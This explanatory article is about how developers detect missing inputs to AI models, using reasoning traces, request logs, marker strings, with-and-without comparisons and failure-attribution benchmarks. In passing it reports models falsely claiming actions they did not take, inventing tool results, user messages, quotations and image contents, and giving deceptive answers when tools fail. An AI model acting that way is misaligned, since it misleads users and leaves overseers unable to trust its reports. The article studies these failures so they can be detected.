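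A much better-documented case of a hidden instruction did not involve a reasoning trace. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and usually no more than 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problems. After users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

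A trace might have helped a user discover this instruction, for instance if the model had written that it needed to stay under 25 words. Removing the line and comparing the results showed that the instruction was making the code worse, which a trace probably wouldn't have shown.

The instruction was one of three changes behind the complaints that spring. The others were a lower default level of reasoning effort and the bug described earlier, which deleted the model's previous reasoning. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. A user with a few bad traces would have found it even harder to separate the three causes.

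Anthropic also checked whether its code review tool could have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when the tool had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is now giving the tool access to more code, which seems sensible. The published result doesn't include a run of Opus 4.7 without the extra code, so it doesn't show how much that code mattered.

### Solutions remembered from training

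Sometimes a model gives the right answer without information it should need. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, comes from the history of real software projects, so a model may have seen both the problems and their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends that developers stop using it.

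OpenAI found in an audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

Flawed tests can help expose memorized solutions. Suppose a problem asks for a new setting that stops a program from creating duplicate files. The test passes only if the setting is called "skip_existing", but the problem never mentions that name. A programmer who solved the problem correctly would probably choose another name and fail. If a model passes, it may have remembered the original solution.

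The model's trace could provide further evidence. If it includes the version in which the project added "skip_existing", and that information isn't in the context, the model almost certainly learned it in training. If the trace uses the name without comment, the model may have remembered it or guessed correctly. To be sure, a developer would have to search the whole context, including any files the model opened while working.

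OpenAI initially recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The pass rate alone can't show how much of that rise came from greater skill and how much from memory. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, using software that looked for flawed problems by reviewing the models' attempts, information about each task, and traces of the models' failures.

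### How well the cases are confirmed

The table ranks the main cases from best to least confirmed. Anthropic's cases come first because the company found the faulty code and the harmful instruction in its own product. Cases based on users' reports come last, though some of those users checked their claims carefully.

| Case | Best confirmation | What reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning and hidden instruction | The company found and reversed both changes | Nothing reported |
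| Benchmark problems seen in training | A company audit | Could show remembered details |
| o3's false claims about its actions | The company's admission, supported by controlled tests | Let a monitor find deception in real use |
| Gemini 3 and the date | One user turned on the missing tool | Nothing reported |
| Claude Code's invented tool results | Several users' reports, including a check of a raw log | Little, since the log settled the matter |
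| Claude Code's invented user messages | Two users who knew what they had typed | Showed the false instruction |
| Antigravity's missing component | One user's search of the project's history | Nothing reported |
| Gemini 3's list of tools | One user's post | Supplied all the evidence |

The order is debatable in places. Antigravity's missing component, for example, has better evidence behind it than many of the complaints about Claude Code, but only one person reported it.

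These cases also give a distorted picture of how useful traces are, because people share the striking ones. They are more likely to share a case of a model's "temporal shock" than one of a slightly wrong airfare, which they may not even notice.

Suppose missing inputs cause 1,000 bad answers. In 50 of them, the displayed reasoning clearly reveals the problem, and users report half of these. In the other 950, nothing looks unusual, and users report 1 percent. Of the roughly 35 reports, about 25 include reasoning that reveals the problem. Someone who studied only the reports would conclude that reasoning reveals the problem about 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent.

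OpenAI's monitoring avoided part of this bias because it examined a representative set of conversations, whether or not anyone had complained. But it could flag only problems that were visible in the traces. To find the others, OpenAI would also have needed to compare each conversation with a record of what the user and the tools had supplied.

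## Using traces to find a missing input

Debugging usually starts with an answer that looks wrong. Suppose the user who asked about sales in the north complains that the chart shows a rise of 4 percent, not 12. A developer who suspects a failed upload can investigate in six steps:

1. Read the trace for signs of a gap.
2. Inspect the exact context that the application sent to the model.
3. Put a marker string in the chart and ask the model for it.
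4. Ask the original question many times with the chart and many times without it, and compare the answers.
5. Repair the part of the application that lost the chart.
6. Run the original request again.

The first two steps take minutes and the later ones take longer, but each can settle something that the one before it leaves open.

### Reading the trace and the request

The clearest sign of a missing input is a remark such as "not attached" or "I can't see an image". Words like "assume" and "typically" are weaker signs, because models also use them when they have everything they need. Values without a source take longer to spot, because the developer has to check each figure in the trace against the context or the user's original file. In trace A, the growth rate of 10 to 15 percent appears in neither. In trace B, the model attributes 50 million and 56 million to the chart, but the user's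 file shows 75 million and 78 million.

A mismatch like this could mean that the chart is missing, that the application sent a different chart, or that the model misread the right one. A trace with no warning signs doesn't rule out a failed upload, especially if the developer sees only a summary, which can leave out a remark about the missing chart.

The request log narrows this down. The developer should record the request at the last moment before it leaves the application, because an earlier log may show only what the application intended to send. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded requests this way for entire multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work on a task together. A small program between the agents and the model copied every request, response and tool interaction without requiring changes to the agents.

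In the chart example, the log contains the user's question but no image. This shows that the application never sent the chart, which neither trace could prove. If a log does contain an image, the developer should open it and compare it with the user's file, because it could be blank or belong to another request.

The log covers only the application's side. The provider of a hosted model may shrink an image before the model processes it, and with a self-hosted model, a faulty template may leave the image out. The logged request looks normal in both cases.

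### Marker strings

A *marker string* is a random string that a developer places in an input, so that a model that repeats it must have received the input. The developer could print 7f3a91c4 in a corner of the chart, upload it by the same route as the user, and ask, "What code appears in the corner of the chart? If you can't see one, write 'none'." Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so there are

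16⁸ = 4,294,967,296

possible strings, and a blind guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. A near miss is also convincing. Only 1 + 8 × 15 = 121 strings match the marker in at least seven places, so a guess gets that close about once in 35 million tries.

The developer has to compare the strings, because a model without the image may make up a code. When Asadi and colleagues asked for the number on a license plate without attaching a photo, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate.

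If the model repeats the marker correctly, it received the chart in a form it could read, which the developer can't confirm from the request log. This holds only if the marker appears nowhere else in the context, such as in the file name, and the developer uses a new one for each test. A long document needs different markers near its beginning, middle and end, because software that cuts off long files would remove only the later ones.

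A wrong or missing marker is harder to interpret. The chart may have arrived with the small print too blurred to read, so the test is worth repeating with larger print. The test also directs the model's attention to the corner of the chart, so it can't show whether the model looks at the chart when someone asks about sales.

### Removing and restoring the chart

Repeated runs can show whether the missing chart explains the bad answer. To remove the chart, the developer should leave out the image item, as the fault did, rather than substitute a black image, which a model may react to differently.

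Suppose the model answers 4 percent in 18 of 20 runs with the chart, and never answers 12 percent. Without the chart, it answers 12 percent in 11 runs and reports a missing image in most of the others. The failed upload then probably caused the 12 percent answer the user received. If the model had often answered 12 percent in both conditions, restoring the chart wouldn't have solved the problem, and the developer would need to find out why the model misreads the chart.

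Twenty runs of each kind are plenty for a difference this large, but a developer would need about 200 of each to reliably detect a drop in an answer's frequency from 90 to 80 percent.

Asadi and colleagues propose a similar comparison as a general diagnostic. They argue that if a model's answers to some type of question barely change when the image is removed, the model isn't basing those answers on the image. That inference is weaker for questions with predictable answers. Asking the model whether it needed the chart is a poor substitute for this comparison, because models often misjudge how much a missing input matters.

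### Repairing and rerunning

Suppose the developer finds that the application waits five seconds for an upload and then sends the question without the file. The fix is to make the application wait longer and, if the upload still fails, tell the user instead of sending the question.

The explanation is unconfirmed until the developer reruns the request, and one successful rerun is weak evidence if the fault is intermittent. If 2 percent of uploads fail at random, a single rerun would succeed 98 percent of the time without any repair, and 150 reruns in a row would all succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048). Deliberately slowing an upload to more than five seconds is a faster test because it recreates the cause. The developer should also rerun some requests that don't need an image, in case the repair blocks them.

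### What one response is worth

A developer often has a single response and no log. How much they can learn from the response depends on how often uploads fail and how often the model wrongly reports a missing input.

Suppose that 2 percent of uploads fail, and that the model wrongly reports a missing image in 0.5 percent of the successful ones. Both figures are assumptions. For the model's behavior after a failed upload, the calculation uses the rates from OpenAI's missing-image test, 0.87 for o3 and 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the upload failed, given a confident answer from o3, is

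(0.02 × 0.87) / (0.02 × 0.87 + 0.98 × 0.995) = 0.0174 / 0.9925 ≈ 0.018.

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 uploads, of which 200 fail.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Upload failed, confident answer | 174 | 18 |
| Upload failed, reported missing | 26 | 182 |
| Upload succeeded, confident answer | 9,751 | 9,751 |
| Upload succeeded, reported missing | 49 | 49 |
| Chance of a failed upload after a confident answer | 1.8% | 0.18% |
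| Chance of a failed upload after a report | 35% | 79% |

A confident answer from o3 is almost no evidence that the chart arrived, because it lowers the chance of a failed upload only from 2 to 1.8 percent. The same answer from gpt-5-thinking lowers it to about 0.2 percent. If o3 reports that the chart is missing, it is probably wrong, because failed uploads are rare and o3 seldom reports them.

The published rates are based only on responses, so the table doesn't show what a developer could learn from the traces. If half of the traces behind o3's 174 confident answers mentioned the missing image, reading them would reveal another 87 failures. The calculation also counts a response as reporting a missing image whenever OpenAI's grader didn't classify it as deceptive, though some of these responses may have been vaguer.

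The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the models wrongly reported a missing image in 5 percent of successful uploads instead of 0.5 percent, the chance that an upload had failed would be only 27 percent after a report from gpt-5-thinking and 5 percent after one from o3. A rate that high is plausible, since models given the math figures in Croteau and Heffernan's study called the problem unsolvable in at least 7 percent of runs.

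The chance that an upload failed also depends on how likely a failure was before the developer read the response. A developer investigating a complaint already has reason to suspect one. If the chance starts at 50 percent, a confident answer from o3 leaves it at about 47 percent, while one from gpt-5-thinking lowers it to about 8 percent.

### Finding the faulty step in a long log

An agent may lose an input at step 4 and give a wrong answer at step 60. Several research groups have tested whether AI models can read the log of a run like this and find where it went wrong.

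Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours finding the correct answers, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial judgments.

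When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but even then it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guesses. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of more than 90 steps.

These results are less discouraging for a developer who only needs to know where to start looking. On the logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, GPT-4o read the whole log and came within five steps of the error 43 percent of the time. Its misses could also be large, since *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which tested a small Qwen model on the same benchmark, found that many predictions for these logs were off by more than 30 steps. The methods were better at identifying which agent caused the most failures overall, so they might help a developer find the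 component that loses inputs most often, even if they are usually wrong about a single failure.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. It collected 148 agent logs containing 841 errors and asked models to find and categorize every error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right for 18 percent of errors on research tasks and 5 percent on programming tasks. Part of the difficulty was the length of the programming logs, which averaged over 600,000 tokens. Three of the eight models couldn't accept them.

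TRAIL has a category for context handling failures, which covers agents that lose track of context or instructions they received. In one example, an agent printed a tool's entire output despite an instruction to print no more than 500 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.18 on this category, and every other model scored zero. These scores suggest that models are bad at noticing when an agent neglects context it was given. The same may or may not be true for context the agent never received.

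### What the log has to contain

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the input it was responding to, which seriously limits their use for finding a missing input. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably locate the cause of at least 21 percent of these failures from the agents' outputs alone.

The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete logs. An AI agent tried to find the source of each failure, first with the full log and then with parts of it removed. The table shows how often it identified the agent or component at fault and the step where the failure occurred.

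| Log contents | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy at finding the step fell most when the inputs were missing. Chen and colleagues also let the agent rerun the failed system from a suspected step to test what would have happened otherwise, much as a developer would by restoring the chart. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, which means the agent found the right step in about seven more of the 220 failures.

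Under their definition, the decisive error can come after the first one. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that component is responsible. In an application with a program that checks uploads, the decisive error behind the failed chart would be that program letting the request through, though a developer would want to fix the earlier mistake too.

Zhu and Pu's *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) examined more closely which contents matter. They built workflows that update a record and planted a reference to the wrong record at an early step. The mistake had no visible effect until a later step used the reference. Given complete logs, the five models' success rates at finding the step where the fault began ranged from 34 percent (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5).

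When the logs contained only metadata, such as event types, statuses and tool arguments, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5 percent of the time. About 98 percent of their answers blamed the later update, where the damage became visible. A developer might make the same mistake by blaming the step that wrote "12 percent" instead of the upload.

These workflows were artificial, and the same models did much worse on real agent failures. On TraceElephant, they found the decisive step 10 to 24 percent of the time, compared with the 30 percent that Chen and colleagues reported with older models. One likely reason is that Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which could easily have removed the relevant input. With the contents redacted, the models found none of the decisive steps.

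That conflicts with privacy, because companies often redact logs to protect their customers. A partial solution is to log each input's size and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. This would show whether the user's chart was in the request without storing the chart, but it wouldn't help a developer who needs to know what the chart contained.

Both studies concern failures in general, so they don't measure how much logs help to expose fabricated results. Systems that automate scientific research show why logs could help a lot. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four ways these systems go wrong, including *post-hoc selection bias*. Suppose a system runs 20 experiments and reports only the best. Its paper would contain a real result but no sign of the other 19 experiments, which a log of every run would show. The log would also expose an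 invented result, since no run would match it.

### When the log doesn't contain the answer

A model that searches a log for a missing input can itself lack information it needs. Zhu and Pu created pairs of identical logs, but the fault had begun at a different step in each log. No reader could tell which step was at fault, so the correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. They told the models to do this when necessary. In a second version, they also told the models to rule out other possible origins before answering.

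| Model | Named an origin without enough evidence | With the instruction to rule out others | Abstained needlessly | With the instruction to rule out others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

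Two models named an origin every time, regardless of the instructions. A developer who gave them an incomplete log would get a specific explanation with no sign that it was a guess. When the researchers removed much more of the log, every model stopped naming origins, so the risk of an unmarked guess seems greatest when a log looks complete.

### Faults planted for a test

Newer benchmarks are much larger because researchers plant the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if it then failed. Its labels are therefore more certain than human judgments. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already do almost perfectly on them.

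But high scores on planted errors can be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The classifier processed each step separately, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found 59 percent.

In nearly every run, the agent's reasoning stopped after the error, a second clue left by the planting process. Language models trained on these runs scored almost 100 percent, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

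On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 66 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors mostly came from different kinds of tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

Developers who test an alarm by deleting charts face the same risk. The alarm may learn to recognize some side effect of the deletion, such as an unusual file name, and then miss real failures. Even a small collection of past failures from actual use is a better test.

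### Checking inputs before the model runs

It's usually better to catch a missing chart before the model can invent one. The application can confirm that the request contains an image, and that the file opens and matches what the user uploaded. These checks take little time and don't rely on the model to report accurately what it received.

An application may not know that a request needs an image. If it registered an upload, it can require the request to include an image. If the user forgot to attach the chart, the only clue may be the words "the chart". Blocking every such message without an image would also block questions about a chart the user described in text. Asking "Did you mean to attach a chart?" would be less disruptive.

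Agents need similar checks at every step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a method called AgentRx, in which a language model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and then tests each step against them. For example, a rule might require the agent to open a file successfully before analyzing it. AgentRx applies its rules after a failure, but an application could apply some of them while the agent is running. A rule that is too strict would then stop runs that were going well, and a rule that only checks whether a file was opened would not detect that it was the wrong file.

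### Error messages for empty results

When a tool returns nothing, the model has to guess what happened. A search that found no documents calls for a different response than one that failed because the connection timed out, and the application usually has the information to tell them apart.

A clear error message doesn't guarantee an honest answer, since even gpt-5-thinking sometimes gave deceptive responses when its browsing tools were broken. Error messages can also lead an agent to repeat a call that will never work, which wastes time and money. A retry limit helps, but it may stop the agent just before a temporary fault clears.

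A false status message, such as an attachment count that includes a failed upload, may be worse than no message at all, so an application should count the attachments in the finished request rather than the files the user selected.

### Requiring quotations

Another safeguard is to make the model quote the passage it relied on. If a user asks about the notice period in a contract, the model must copy the clause, and software searches the contract for those exact words. If the contract never arrived, the search fails.

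The software check is essential because models can invent quotations. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro what language a newspaper in a photo was in, without supplying the photo. The model answered Spanish and cited the newspaper's name and two headlines as evidence.

Exact matching causes false alarms when the model corrects a typo or the scanned text contains errors. Looser matching reduces these but may accept a phrase that appears in most contracts. Some correct answers, such as "The contract doesn't mention a notice period," have no passage to quote. Charts are even harder to check, because software can check a printed label but not the height of a bar.

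Requiring evidence can also make models refuse too often. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on about a third of the answerable cases when told to rule out alternatives. A developer might accept that for medical questions to get fewer invented answers, but in a shopping assistant it would probably drive users away.

### Comparing answers while the application runs

An application can also run each request with and without the image, and withhold the answer if it doesn't change. Asadi and colleagues recommend this kind of check. They report that in a companion study of AI models for heart imaging, a system that used such comparisons reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. The system also rephrased questions and cross-checked different kinds of data, so the comparisons may account for only part of the reduction.

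The check at least doubles the number of model calls, and it raises false alarms on predictable questions. If most sales charts show a rise, the model will answer "Yes, sales rose" with or without the chart, and the application will withhold a correct answer.

It can also miss the failure it is supposed to catch. If the upload failed, neither run has the chart. Suppose that without the chart the model answers 12 percent in 30 percent of runs and gives a different figure in each of the rest. Two such runs would agree only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 91 percent, the application would wrongly attribute the difference to the chart. Several runs of each kind would show that both sets of answers vary in the same way, but that multiplies the number of runs again.

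For most applications, it therefore makes sense to check the request first and save repeated runs for high-stakes questions. With better checks, a developer should also put less trust in the model's own reports of a missing image, even though the model behaves the same. Suppose a check catches 95 percent of the 200 failed uploads in the earlier calculation, so that only 10 reach gpt-5-thinking. The model would report about 9 of them and raise the same 49 false alarms, so its reports would be right only about 16 percent of the time, down from 79.
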